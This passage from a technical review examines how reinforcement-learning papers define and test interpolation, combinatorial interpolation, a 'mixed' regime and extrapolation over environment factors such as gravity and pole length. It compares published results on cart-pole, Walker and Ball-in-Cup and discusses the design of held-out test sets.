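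Widening the arms of the L shrinks the area that the rules classify differently but doesn't eliminate it. If the arms have equal width and the ranges have equal length, the untrained part of the square is a smaller square in the corner, and the edge of the hull runs along that square's diagonal. The rules therefore classify half of the new combinations differently, however wide the arms are. With three factors that vary one at a time, the hull fills a sixth of the box.

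The choice of rule can change the reported results for the same agent. Suppose an agent scores 90 at (0.8, 0.8), 40 at (0.5, 0.5) and 20 at (0.2, 0.5). Under the range rule, it averages 65 for combinatorial interpolation and 20 for extrapolation. The hull rule counts (0.5, 0.5) as extrapolation instead, which raises the averages to 90 and 30.

There is some physical justification for using the hull. On level ground, the friction force on a sliding object is the friction coefficient times the object's weight, and weight is proportional to gravity, so the force varies with the product $f \times g$. In training this product runs from 0.5 to 1. At (0.8, 0.8) it is 0.64, which is within that range, but at (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.25, half the lowest value in training. An agent that has to stop a sliding object there has less friction to work with than it ever had in training, even though it has seen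 both numbers before. Every context in the hull has a product of at least 0.5.

However, this depends on how the two factors combine. If only their ratio mattered, (0.5, 0.5) would be equivalent to (1, 1), which is in the training set. Gravity and pole length in the cart-pole task may offset each other in roughly this way. In that case, (0.5, 0.5) would lie outside the hull even though it would be nothing new to the agent. The geometry of the parameters isn't enough to determine which contexts are hard, because it doesn't capture what the parameters do.

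The hull is little use for factors whose values have no order. Suppose an agent trains on red cubes, red balls and blue cubes, and is tested on a blue ball, which is a new combination of familiar values. Coding red and cube as 0 and blue and ball as 1 gives the training contexts (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and puts the blue ball at (1, 1), outside their hull. Applied literally, the hull rule would class this standard example of combinatorial interpolation as extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues avoid this by using the geometric hull only for factors whose values have an order. For other factors, they say, the hull contains just the values sampled in training, so the rule again depends on whether the agent has seen each value.

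The rule based on ranges also has a gap. Kirk and colleagues point out that a researcher can train on two separate ranges of an ordered factor and test between them, which they call interpolation along a single axis. For example, an agent could train on pole lengths of 0.35 to 0.45 and 0.65 to 0.75, then be tested at 0.55. The agent has never seen that length, so the test is not a new combination of training values, but the length still lies between the training extremes and inside the hull. A careful protocol would label such tests separately.

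The definition of full interpolation also causes trouble if read strictly, because it requires a test context to belong to the training set. Prasanna and colleagues trained on 100 sampled carts, and a new cart with gravity 12.25 and a pole of 0.6 is almost certain not to be among them. A set of 100 separate points is not convex, so the new cart would count as combinatorial interpolation under the hull rule, although nobody uses the term that way. The definition makes sense only if the training set means the region from which the contexts were sampled, and the number of samples is treated separately.

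The rule based on single values is the better reading of "combinatorial interpolation" because it fits the survey's diagram, its worked example and its use of unordered factors. A paper that uses the term for ordered factors still needs to list the training and test values, since readers who use the hull will draw the boundary in a different place.

### Systematicity and productivity

Kirk and colleagues connect these regimes to compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. They take their account of it from *Compositionality Decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2020), a study of how neural networks generalise in language. The study distinguishes five forms of compositional generalisation, two of which correspond to regimes.

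The first of these is systematicity, which means recombining known parts and rules. In the survey's example, an agent that has learned the basics of stacking blocks can stack them in new configurations. Combinatorial interpolation tests this because it combines values that the agent has seen only separately.

Productivity is the ability to generalise to examples longer than those in training. For instance, a language learner might understand longer sentences than any they have heard, or a block-stacking agent might build with more blocks than it used in training. Kirk and colleagues match productivity with extrapolation along one or more factors, provided the factors are ordered or continuous.

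The other three forms need more than a choice of training and test contexts:

- Substitutivity is the ability to cope when an equivalent replaces some component. An agent has it if it treats a block of a new colour like any other block. A test needs synonyms in the instructions, or objects and tools that are interchangeable.
- Localism concerns whether the meaning of a part depends on the whole around it. A test would compare how an agent interprets two commands given separately and given together.
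- Overgeneralisation concerns exceptions, and a test would look at how the agent responds when a rule of the environment or the language has one.

To test for systematicity, a researcher must be sure that the test combinations did not appear in training, which requires an environment with explicit factors. If a game generates its levels from a seed, the researcher cannot easily check whether a particular combination appeared in the training levels.

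The correspondence is closer for some factors than for others. The number of blocks is a natural measure of length, since a tower of ten has more parts than a tower of five. Gravity is a poor measure of length because a gravity of 19.6 isn't made of more parts than one of 9.8, and an agent that handles the higher value may have learned nothing about composition. Systematicity also suits some factors better than others. Colour and shape make good parts because a blue ball is blue in the same way as a blue cube. Friction and gravity, however, combine into a single force, so an agent that fails at (0.5, 0.5) may have recombined its knowledge correctly but had no practice with a force that weak. Such a test alone isn't enough to infer a failure of systematicity.

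### The ordering of difficulty

Kirk and colleagues arrange the protocols by how much they demand of an agent, in a partial ordering that leaves some pairs of protocols unranked.

A protocol gets easier with more training contexts if the shape of the training region stays the same. More training steps also help, but often only up to a point, because they add little variety. Widening the training range along the extrapolating factor is related to both of these changes. A protocol gets harder as more factors extrapolate or appear in new combinations.

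These statements rank two protocols only if they don't conflict. Extrapolating along two factors after training on 10 contexts is harder than extrapolating along one of them after training on 1,000, because it involves more factors and fewer training contexts. If the two-factor protocol has 1,000 training contexts and the one-factor protocol has 10, the statements conflict and don't determine which is harder.

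The type of factor matters as well. Kirk and colleagues call a factor ordinal if its values have an order, as with mass or the number of objects, and cardinal if its values are unordered labels, such as game modes. The second usage is unusual, since "cardinal" more often refers to numbers that express a quantity, and many writers would call these factors categorical. Following Ke, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Parametric Generalization for Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, they give this order, from easiest to hardest:

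1. interpolation along ordinal factors
2. interpolation along cardinal factors
3. extrapolation along ordinal factors
4. extrapolation along cardinal factors

The labels of a cardinal factor are unordered, so none lies between two others. Interpolation along such a factor can therefore only mean a new combination, in which a label seen in training appears with some value of another factor for the first time. Extrapolation means a label that never occurred in training. In a video game, interpolation would combine a known game mode with a known setting that it wasn't paired with in training, and extrapolation would involve a new game mode.

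It makes sense to put new labels last, because the labels already seen may hold no information about a new one. A mass of 12, by contrast, has a definite relation to masses of 8 and 10, so an agent that has learned how behaviour changes from 8 to 10 has some basis for handling 12.

The survey presents this order of difficulty as likely, without measurements of its own, and some cases don't fit it well. A new block colour is a new label, so it belongs in the hardest category, but it makes no difference to an agent whose observations don't include colour, and an agent that does see colour needs only to ignore it. Difficulty varies just as much among ordinal factors. The image-based agents of Prasanna and colleagues coped with unfamiliar gravity but not with unfamiliar pole lengths. Both required extrapolation along one ordinal factor from a single training context, so the order gives no reason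 to expect a difference. The order also doesn't fit the MountainCar result of Packer and colleagues, where A2C scored higher in extrapolation than in interpolation. It is a reasonable first guess for a benchmark designer, but it can't replace checking how hard the individual contexts are.

### Can standard methods extrapolate?

Kirk and colleagues argue that in the harder protocols, where testing involves some form of extrapolation, zero-shot generalisation "is unlikely to occur at all with standard RL methods", because we shouldn't expect a policy to act correctly at values it has never seen. They think such generalisation is still possible, but that it requires prior knowledge (for instance from related environments), assumptions about the variation that the designer builds into the agent, or a way of adapting during the episode.

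The 2018 results don't support this as a general claim. Feed-forward A2C, a standard algorithm, kept most of its performance in extrapolation. One could attribute this to DR, the only part of the extrapolation score that involves no extreme settings.

The Pendulum result rules this out for at least one task. A2C's extrapolation score there was 90.27, a geometric mean of three success rates. None of them can exceed 100, so even if two were perfect, the remaining one must have been at least

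$$\frac{90.27^3}{100^2} \approx 73.6$$

A2C therefore succeeded in at least 73.6% of episodes on each of the two tests with extreme pendulums. Before one of those tests, it had trained on a single pendulum. That protocol is demanding by the survey's ordering, because both factors extrapolate and the training has no variety.

This can happen for a physical reason. A slightly longer pendulum behaves slightly differently, and a policy that keeps correcting its errors can absorb a moderate change. On the cart, pushing towards the side on which the pole is falling is sensible at any gravity, so a policy that learns this in one context can use it in others, though it may need to push more often or sooner. This assumes that nothing abrupt happens outside the training range, such as a reversal of the controls. The assumption is usually sound for masses and lengths because the simulator's designer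 used ordinary physics.

Kirk and colleagues make a stronger case with their own example, NetHack, a dungeon game with many kinds of monsters and objects. They consider it unreasonable to expect an agent trained from scratch on a single level to manage dissimilar levels, where it may meet creatures it has never seen. An agent that can correct its errors still cannot know what an unfamiliar monster does before the monster attacks. The evidence from 2018 covers only small changes to simple physical systems, so it does not bear on this part of the claim.

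The extra assumptions that the survey recommends can help with one kind of extrapolation but hurt with another. For example, a network that treats left and right as mirror images can do worse in a place where they differ. The symmetries that Charniak built into his grid-world network helped only because they also held for the test goals. Kirk and colleagues therefore ask researchers who work on extrapolation to state which assumption they have introduced, analyse how it produces the improvement, and discuss the settings where it would do harm.

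## The mixed regime

A cart-pole context with gravity 19.6 and pole length 0.5 is outside the training range for gravity but inside it for pole length. Since 2024, a few researchers have reported such contexts separately, as a regime between interpolation and extrapolation.

For an exact definition, let $d$ be the number of factors in the context and $k$ the number of factors whose test value lies outside the training range:

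$$k = 0:\ \text{interpolation} \qquad 0 < k < d:\ \text{mixed} \qquad k = d:\ \text{full extrapolation}$$

A context with a single factor can't be mixed. A context with two factors is mixed when exactly one is out of range, and a context with five is mixed when one to four are. The definition assumes that the agent trained on the whole box of ranges. If the training region has another shape, such as an L, then $k = 0$ also includes combinatorial interpolation.

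### How the category got its name

Some researchers have classified contexts as interpolation that others have classified as extrapolation. In 2022, Benjamins and colleagues called a test interpolation if at least part of the context lay within the training distribution, and extrapolation only if the whole context lay outside it. Under that rule, a context with gravity 19.6 and a pole of 0.5 is interpolation.

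In 2024, Prasanna and colleagues gave such contexts their own category, "Inter+Extrapolation". That same year, *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* described the same case but did not test it. Each of its four experiments changes one factor: the time between steps on the cart, the length of a pendulum, the power of a car or the torso mass of a walking robot. André Biedenkapp co-wrote all three papers, so the change from "interpolation" to a separate category took place within one group of collaborators.

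In 2025, Röder and colleagues adopted the experimental set-up of Prasanna and colleagues and shortened the name to "Mixed". Both papers credit the regimes to the survey by Kirk and colleagues. This is only partly right, because the survey counts contexts in the mixed regime as single-factor extrapolation.

| Source | Label for gravity 19.6 with a pole of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Packer and colleagues | none (not sampled) |
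| Kirk and colleagues | extrapolation along a single factor |
| Benjamins and colleagues | interpolation |
| Prasanna and colleagues | Inter+Extrapolation |
| Röder and colleagues | Mixed |

A reader who compares "interpolation" scores across these papers without checking the definitions could be comparing tests that have no context in common.

### New combinations and pooled test sets

The mixed regime is easy to confuse with combinatorial interpolation because both involve pairings of values not seen in training. In combinatorial interpolation, each value appeared in training separately, whereas in the mixed regime at least one value lies outside the training range.

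Röder and colleagues blur this difference when they write that the mixed regime "probes the ability to interpolate and recombine learned representations". An agent that fails at gravity 19.6 with a pole of 0.6 may be unable to handle gravity 19.6 with any pole, which would not be a failure of recombination. Benjamins and colleagues did test recombination on the cart, using pole length and the interval between the agent's actions. In some of their training sets, each factor ran over its range only while the other was fixed or nearly fixed. Neither of their agents handled the missing combinations reliably, whether or not it received the context as an input.

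A mixed test set also differs from one that combines contexts inside the training region with contexts outside it. Suppose half of the test carts have gravity 9.8 and a pole length of 0.5, and the other half have gravity 19.6 and a pole length of 1.0. The set lies partly inside the training region, but none of its contexts is mixed, because each has either both values inside the training range or both outside it.

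Pooled sets of this kind are common, and their composition depends on the number of factors. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) evaluates agents on a small control problem over coefficients from −10 to 10, where values between −5 and 5 count as interpolation. Interpolation therefore covers half of the evaluation range with one coefficient and a quarter with two. The paper's method, the Decision Adapter, earned an overall reward of around 190 with one coefficient and around 160 with two. The paper notes that the two-coefficient problem is also harder in itself, so the drop can't be attributed to either change alone. The area outside interpolation is also mixed in the two-coefficient case, since half of the total area has one coefficient in range and one out, and a quarter has both out.

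### How the mixed regime grows

The same arithmetic works for any number of factors. Suppose that training covers a fraction $p$ of each factor's full range, where the full range includes every value used in training or testing. Draw a context by picking each factor uniformly and independently from its full range. Each factor lands inside its training range with probability $p$ and outside with probability $1-p$, so the shares are

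$$\text{interpolation} = p^d, \qquad \text{full extrapolation} = (1-p)^d$$

$$\text{mixed} = 1 - p^d - (1-p)^d$$

With $p = 1/2$, the mixed share is the untested part of the box in Packer and colleagues' design.

Röder and colleagues used a task called Ball-in-Cup, in which an agent moves a cup so as to swing up a ball on a string and catch it. The context consists of gravity and string length. Gravity runs from 0.98 to 19.6 overall and from 4.9 to 14.7 in training, so training covers 9.8 of 18.62 units. String length runs from 0.03 to 0.6 overall and from 0.15 to 0.45 in training, which is 0.30 of 0.57. Both fractions come to 10/19, or about 0.526. The shares are therefore

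$$0.526^2 \approx 28\%, \qquad 0.474^2 \approx 22\%, \qquad 2 \times 0.526 \times 0.474 \approx 50\%$$

for interpolation, full extrapolation and the mixed regime. Keeping the same fraction and adding more factors gives:

| Factors | Interpolation | Mixed | Full extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 0% | 47.4% |
| 2 | 27.7% | 49.9% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 74.8% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 93.6% | 2.4% |
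| 10 | 0.16% | 99.78% | 0.06% |

With ten factors, practically every random context is mixed. Even if training covers 90% of each factor's range, interpolation accounts for only 35% of contexts. Nearly all of the remaining 65% are mixed, because it is very rare for all ten factors to fall outside their training ranges at once. A robot that works under many independently varying conditions will therefore spend much of its time in the mixed regime, which the older two-way split leaves out or assigns arbitrarily.

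The label also becomes less informative as it covers more contexts. In the ten-factor case with $p = 10/19$, a mixed context can have one to nine factors out of range, and about 65% of all contexts have four, five or six. For environments like that, counting the factors that extrapolate, as the survey does, is more useful than a single middle category.

These shares depend on how the researcher draws the box. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* also uses Ball-in-Cup, but trains with gravity from 8 to 12 out of a range of 1 to 20, and with string lengths from 0.24 to 0.36 out of a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Training covers 21% of the gravity range and 30% of the string-length range, so 6% of the box is interpolation, 38% is mixed and 55% is full extrapolation.

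### The 2024 experiment on the cart

Prasanna and colleagues worked with Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment from experience and then trains its policy on episodes simulated with that model. They wanted to know whether Dreamer copes better with new physics if it receives the context, and how best to supply it. They compared four agents:

- a default agent, which trained on a single context
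- a hidden-context agent, which trained on 100 contexts but never received their values
- a concatenation agent, which trained on 100 contexts and received their values as part of each observation
- the contextual recurrent state-space model (cRSSM), which feeds the context directly into the learned model's predictions and into the policy

The concatenation agent has to keep the context in its internal memory while it simulates episodes, because only the part that reads observations receives the context. The cRSSM does not need to remember the context, because it is available at every simulated step.

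They tested these agents on the cart and on Walker, a simulated two-legged body that must walk forward under varying gravity and motor strength. The agents that saw many contexts were trained in two settings. In the single-factor setting, one factor varied and the other kept its default value. In the two-factor setting, both varied, with 100 pairs of values drawn from the two training ranges. They trained each agent ten times with different random seeds, for 50,000 steps per run on the cart and 500,000 on Walker.

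The table gives results for the cart with camera images when both gravity and pole length vary. Scores are scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert. Each result is an interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the scores, which limits the influence of outliers.

| Agent | Interpolation | Mixed | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.901 | 0.210 | 0.038 |
| Hidden context | 1.000 | 0.701 | 0.149 |
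| Concatenation | 1.000 | 0.779 | 0.257 |
| cRSSM | 1.000 | 0.826 | 0.334 |

All four agents do worse in the mixed regime than in interpolation, and much worse still in extrapolation. Reporting the mixed regime separately is useful because counting its contexts as interpolation would make the cRSSM look less reliable inside its training range than it is, and counting them as extrapolation would make it look more robust to entirely unfamiliar physics than it is.

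The single-factor tests suggest that the scores in the last row depend more on whether the pole length is unfamiliar than on the number of unfamiliar factors. The cRSSM scored 1.000 outside the training range when only gravity varied in training and testing, but 0.374 when only pole length varied, which is close to its 0.334 in the two-factor test. If the same holds for agents trained on both factors, they score higher in the mixed regime than in full extrapolation mainly because some mixed contexts have a familiar pole length.

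In that case, 0.826 averages two very different groups of contexts and may not be typical of either. An IQM can also make performance on such a mixture look better than the mean does. Suppose half of the mixed scores are 1 and the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 0.75. Their mean is 0.69. The IQM discards the lowest and highest quarters, leaving equal numbers of 1s and scores between 0.375 and 0.75, so it is 0.78.

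Checking this requires knowing how many mixed contexts had unfamiliar gravity and how many had an unfamiliar pole length. The paper's appendix doesn't provide enough information to work this out. It lists six gravity values for the two-factor tests, all outside the training range. That list must be incomplete, because the paper also reports two-factor interpolation scores, which require gravity values inside the range.

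Benjamins and colleagues avoided the problem by plotting performance over the whole plane of two factors instead of averaging by regime. For the cart with varying pole length and action interval, their maps show the worst performance where long intervals were combined with extreme pole lengths. Short intervals caused little trouble even for the agent without the context, probably because an agent that acts more often can correct its errors sooner. A regime label doesn't distinguish very short intervals from very long ones, because both are outside the range.

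With numerical observations instead of images, all four agents scored at least 0.998 on mixed carts, so their scores are too close to rank them. On Walker, the ranking of the agents depends on the regime. With numerical observations and both factors varying, the cRSSM ranked first of the four in interpolation (0.982) but third in the mixed regime (0.820) and in extrapolation (0.677). The hidden-context agent, which receives no context, ranked first in the mixed regime and in extrapolation.

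On Walker with image observations, the cRSSM scored higher than concatenation in the mixed regime (0.843 to 0.823) but lower in extrapolation (0.691 to 0.724). Prasanna and colleagues take the mixed-regime result as a sign that the cRSSM better captures what each factor means separately. A lead of 0.02 is weak evidence for that. An agent that captured this should also have an advantage when both factors are out of range, but the cRSSM had none in extrapolation.

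### The 2025 experiment with inferred contexts

Röder and colleagues built their context-inferring method, Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination (DALI), on the same algorithm. One version adds a second training objective, which ties the inferred context to Dreamer's internal state. They compared DALI with Dreamer trained on many contexts without access to their values, and with two versions of the cRSSM, which received the true values.

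The agents trained for 200,000 steps on Ball-in-Cup and 500,000 on Walker. Each agent again had ten seeds and 100 training contexts. For Walker, motor strength ran from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, with test values down to 0.1 and up to 2.0. Gravity had the same ranges as in Ball-in-Cup.

On Ball-in-Cup with numerical observations, the version of DALI with the extra objective had an IQM of about 0.95 in interpolation, 0.683 in the mixed regime and 0.372 in extrapolation. With images, the figures were 0.944, 0.603 and 0.273. Scores declined much less on Walker, where the best scores with numerical observations were 0.971 in interpolation, 0.872 in the mixed regime and 0.781 in extrapolation, though not all came from the same agent.

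Which agent comes out ahead depends on the regime, as it did in 2024:

| Task and observations | Best in the mixed regime | Best in extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup, numerical | DALI, 0.683 | DALI, 0.372 |
| Ball-in-Cup, images | true context, 0.625 | DALI, 0.273 |
| Walker, numerical | true context, 0.872 | DALI, 0.781 |
| Walker, images | true context, 0.861 | true context, 0.777 |

Agents with the true context led three of the four mixed tests, and DALI led three of the four extrapolation tests. Röder and colleagues suspect that an agent given the true context overfits to the values it saw in training. That would fit these results, since such an agent would lose less performance when only one of its two inputs is unfamiliar. Several margins are small, however. In the one mixed test DALI won, it was only 1.9% ahead of the better of the two agents with the true context.

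The paper's largest relative gain was in extrapolation on Ball-in-Cup with images, where DALI beat Dreamer without context by 96.4%. Both agents mostly failed here, however, with DALI scoring 0.273 and Dreamer about 0.14.

Performance falls much further on Ball-in-Cup than on Walker, and Röder and colleagues offer two reasons. First, Walker's test values for motor strength are less extreme, ranging from 0.1 to 2.0 against a training range of 0.5 to 1.5. Second, motor strength scales the torque at the joints predictably, whereas gravity and string length interact nonlinearly in the swing of the ball.

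The parameter ranges don't support the first reason. The default string length is 0.3, so in multiples of the default, string lengths ran from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and from 0.1 to 2.0 overall. Motor strength, whose default is 1, had the same ranges. Gravity's ranges were the same in both tasks. Measured this way, the two tests extrapolate equally far.

In the same paper, Röder and colleagues also trained agents on Quadruped, a four-legged body with twice as many motors as Walker, and varied gravity and motor strength over the same ranges as before. In extrapolation, the two DALI agents for which they give results scored 0.326 and 0.389, about as low as on Ball-in-Cup. The task may partly be hard at any setting, and they give no interpolation score for comparison. Still, the range of motor strengths alone does not make extrapolation easy.

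The second reason is more plausible, and the reward may also contribute. Ball-in-Cup gives a reward only while the ball is in the cup. An agent whose swing is slightly wrong can receive no reward in an entire episode, while a walker with a slightly wrong gait can still move forward and get part of the reward. Neither study varies the reward scheme, so the reward's effect remains a guess.

### One-factor and two-factor tests in the same average

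Both papers combine different experiments in their main extrapolation scores. Röder and colleagues average over agents trained in three settings: only gravity varying, only the other factor varying, and both varying. Their mixed score comes only from agents trained with both factors varying, because the other agents have no second training range for a factor to stay inside. Prasanna and colleagues also pool the settings, along with the two tasks, in their overall comparison, but they report each setting separately in a table, which is the source of the cart results above.

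Pooling means that the label depends on the agent's training as well as on the test. For example, Ball-in-Cup with gravity 19.6 and the default string length of 0.3 is a mixed context for an agent that trained with both factors varying. The papers count the same context as extrapolation for an agent that trained with the string fixed at 0.3, even though that agent saw this string length in every training episode.

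The pooled score is therefore not a measure of full extrapolation, and it can differ from one considerably. The separate results of Prasanna and colleagues give an idea of the size of the effect. For the cRSSM on the cart with images, a simple average of the two single-factor scores and the two-factor score is 0.57, far above the 0.334 for full extrapolation. (The papers compute an IQM over all the individual scores, so their pooled figure would be somewhat different.)

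Pooling can also lower the score. On Walker with numerical observations, the hidden-context agent scored 0.764 with gravity alone out of range, 0.571 with motor strength alone out of range, and 0.764 with both, for an average of 0.70. Oddly, it scored higher with both factors out of range than with motor strength alone. This is probably because the agent tested with both out of range had also trained with both varying, and that broader experience may have made its policy more robust.

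The Ball-in-Cup score falls from 0.683 in the mixed regime to 0.372 in extrapolation, but the two scores cover different sets of agents. The first comes only from agents with broad training, while the second also includes agents with narrow training. The effect of a second factor leaving its range could therefore be smaller or larger than the fall suggests. To isolate that effect, one would have to take only the agents trained with both factors varying and compare their scores with one factor out of range and with both.

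### Recent papers with only two test sets

No other paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have adopted the "Mixed" label. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), which trains a single policy to race unfamiliar vehicles, divides contexts into those within the training distribution and those outside it. This split doesn't distinguish held-out vehicles that are unusual in every respect from those that are unusual in only one.

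The DALI paper introduced the short name, but *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks*, whose authors include all four from DALI, drops it and returns to two test sets. Many of its tasks pair a continuous factor with one that has only two values. On the cart, for example, pole length varies, and the controls are either normal or reversed. The agent meets both kinds of controls in training, so this factor can't go outside its training range. The extrapolation set combines unfamiliar pole lengths with either kind of controls, so every context in it is mixed by the 2025 definition.

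In the same paper's version of Ball-in-Cup, both factors are continuous, and the extrapolation set takes both from outside their training ranges, so it tests full extrapolation. The mixed contexts, 38% of the box, are in neither test set. The paper's overall extrapolation score averages results from mixed tests on some tasks and full extrapolation on others. For tasks like Ball-in-Cup, it leaves out mixed contexts, as Packer and colleagues did in 2018.

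## How held-out contexts are chosen

Several design decisions affect regime scores, including whether to leave mixed contexts out of both test sets, as in the 2026 version of Ball-in-Cup. A researcher has to choose which factors vary, set their training ranges, sample the training contexts, define the test regions, reserve some contexts for tuning and fix the amount of training. Two studies that define interpolation the same way can still test quite different things if they make these decisions differently.

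### Factors and training ranges

Most simulators have more adjustable parameters than one study can vary. *CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) gives a collection of standard environments 131 such parameters, 98% of which affect the dynamics. Any parameter that the researcher doesn't vary keeps its default value in both training and testing. A good interpolation score for gravity and pole length therefore doesn't measure how well the agent would perform if the cart's push were weaker.

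Researchers choose the ranges largely by judgement. Benjamins and colleagues noticed that papers testing agents on unfamiliar pole lengths had used different lengths and distributions, which made the results hard to compare, so their library supplies fixed bounds.

Every context in a range should at least be solvable. *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*, a 2018 paper, introduced a small game called the jumping task, in which a block moves from left to right and must jump over an obstacle. The jump succeeds only if it starts at one exact moment. If the obstacle stands at pixel 17 or closer to the left edge, the block can't clear it. A test set with such obstacles would lower every agent's score, however well it generalised.

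A wide training range can also include contexts that require opposite behaviour, and an agent without access to the context can't learn to handle both. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises choosing the training distribution carefully for such agents. Training on only one kind of context avoids the conflict but leaves the agent unprepared for the other.

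### Number, density and spread of training contexts

Packer and colleagues drew a new context for every episode, so their agents trained in thousands of contexts. The 2024 cart experiment used 100 contexts fixed in advance. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* uses 20 contexts for training, 20 for testing inside the training range and 20 for testing outside it, and runs ten episodes in each test context. Repeating episodes averages out chance within a context, but the score still depends on which 20 contexts were drawn.

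A fixed number of contexts covers the training region less densely as the number of factors grows. A hundred contexts could form a grid of ten gravities by ten pole lengths, but with five factors, a grid with only three values of each needs $3^5 = 243$ contexts. A held-out context inside the training range can therefore be very close to a training context or rather far from all of them.

How training contexts are spread out can matter as much as how many there are. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the number of training contexts fixed and changed only their arrangement. In their version of the jumping task, the obstacle has 26 possible positions and the floor 11 possible heights, which makes 286 tasks. Agents trained on 18 of these and were tested on the other 268. In the "wide" grid,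 the training tasks are spread out to test interpolation. In the "narrow" grid, they are packed together to test extrapolation, and in the random grid, they are picked at random, as in same-distribution testing.

The agents learned by imitating optimal play in the training tasks, not by trial and error. The table gives the percentage of test tasks they solved, averaged over 100 runs. Random convolutions pass each image through a random filter, so the agent can't rely on the image's exact appearance. Policy similarity embeddings (PSEs) train the network to represent two states alike if the best actions from both onward are the same.

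| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| PSEs | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random convolutions | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random convolutions and PSEs | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

The best method's score fell by almost 35 percentage points when the training tasks were packed together. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it then solved only tasks near the training tasks. Neither the wide grid nor the random grid was consistently easier. Random convolutions alone did much better on the random grid, while standard regularisation did better on the wide one.

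The random grid also tests a mix of interpolation and extrapolation. Eighteen random training tasks will almost never include all four corners of the plane, so some test tasks will lie outside the region that the training tasks span. The same is usually true of any same-distribution test with few training contexts.

Whether a wider range of training contexts helps depends on the agent. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents that plan their actions with a learned model of the environment. Some of these agents also infer the context from their most recent steps and feed it into the model. On a cart-and-pole task with varying push force and pole length, a wider training range improved test results only for the agent that inferred the context.

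Some methods make up for a lack of training contexts by generating artificial data. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) starts from a single context and uses a linear approximation of how transitions and rewards change near it. The agent then also trains on artificial data for neighbouring contexts. This relies on the environment changing smoothly with the context. It also makes the regimes harder to tell apart, because a nearby test context is not entirely new to the agent even if it was never simulated during training.

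### Four regimes from two factors

Suppose a researcher wants to test every regime on the cart and keeps the training ranges from the 2024 experiment, with gravity from 4.9 to 14.7 and pole length from 0.35 to 0.75. These ranges form a rectangle. To test new combinations, the researcher must keep part of that rectangle out of training, for example the corner with gravity above 12.25 and poles shorter than 0.45. This corner spans a quarter of each range, so it covers a sixteenth of the rectangle. The researcher draws training contexts uniformly from the rectangle, discards any that fall in the corner, and stops after keeping 100.

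The test sets could then look like this:

| Test set | Gravity | Pole length |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 4.9 to 14.7 | 0.35 to 0.75, without the reserved corner |
| Combinatorial interpolation | 12.25 to 14.7 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| Mixed, gravity outside | 14.7 to 19.6 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| Mixed, pole length outside | 4.9 to 14.7 | 0.75 to 1.0 |
| Full extrapolation | 14.7 to 19.6 | 0.75 to 1.0 |

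The mixed set with unfamiliar gravity leaves out poles shorter than 0.45, because training never paired such poles with strong gravity. If the agent failed on them, the cause could be either the unfamiliar gravity or the missing combination. Testing the two mixed sets separately shows which factor causes failures. For simplicity, this example extrapolates only upwards. A full design would also test weaker gravity and shorter poles than those in training.

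The choice of corner can make a big difference to how hard the test is. How fast an unattended pole falls depends on gravity divided by pole length. This ratio reaches 42 in the reserved corner but never exceeds 35 in training, so some of the new combinations contain a pole that falls faster than any in training. If the researcher had reserved the corner with strong gravity and long poles (above 0.65), the ratio would have run from about 16 to 23, which is ordinary for this agent because the default cart has a ratio of 19.6. Both designs test combinatorial interpolation, but the second is probably much easier.

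### New points and gaps

Researchers use "interpolation" both for testing on new values within a range that training covered throughout and for testing on values inside a gap that training skipped. Röder and colleagues run the first kind of test. In their single-factor setting, they sample 100 training values uniformly from a factor's range and test on unseen values from the same range.

A test context in a gap between training ranges can be much further from the training contexts than a new one drawn from within a range. If 100 pole lengths are spread over a range of 0.4, neighbouring lengths are 0.004 apart on average, and a new length typically lies about 0.002 from the nearest one. In the design with two separate training ranges that Kirk and colleagues describe, a test length of 0.55 might fall between one range that ends at 0.45 and another that starts at 0.65. The nearest training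 length is then at least 0.1 away, about fifty times as far. An agent could pass the test on new points by treating each pole like its nearest neighbour from training, but in the gap it would have to work out how behaviour should change between the two groups of poles.

With two factors, the shape of the gap also matters. If the researcher removes every context with a pole between 0.5 and 0.6, the agent never sees such a pole at any gravity. If the researcher removes only the contexts that also have gravity between 8 and 12, the training region surrounds the gap. The agent still sees poles of 0.55, but only under weaker or stronger gravity, so the gap tests combinatorial interpolation.

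### Two value spaces in CausalWorld

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) provides a general version of this design for a simulated three-fingered robot that moves blocks into a goal shape. Each variable has two separate sets of values. Space A is for training and for tests within the training range, and space B is for tests outside it. The mass of a block, for example, ranges from 0.015 to 0.045 in A and from 0.045 to 0.1 in B.

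A researcher can write a test region as a product of these spaces. With three variables, $A_1 \times A_2 \times A_3$ tests interpolation and $B_1 \times B_2 \times B_3$ tests full extrapolation. The product $A_1 \times B_2 \times A_3$ extrapolates only in the second variable, so it belongs to the mixed regime. Five variables give 32 such products, 30 of them mixed.

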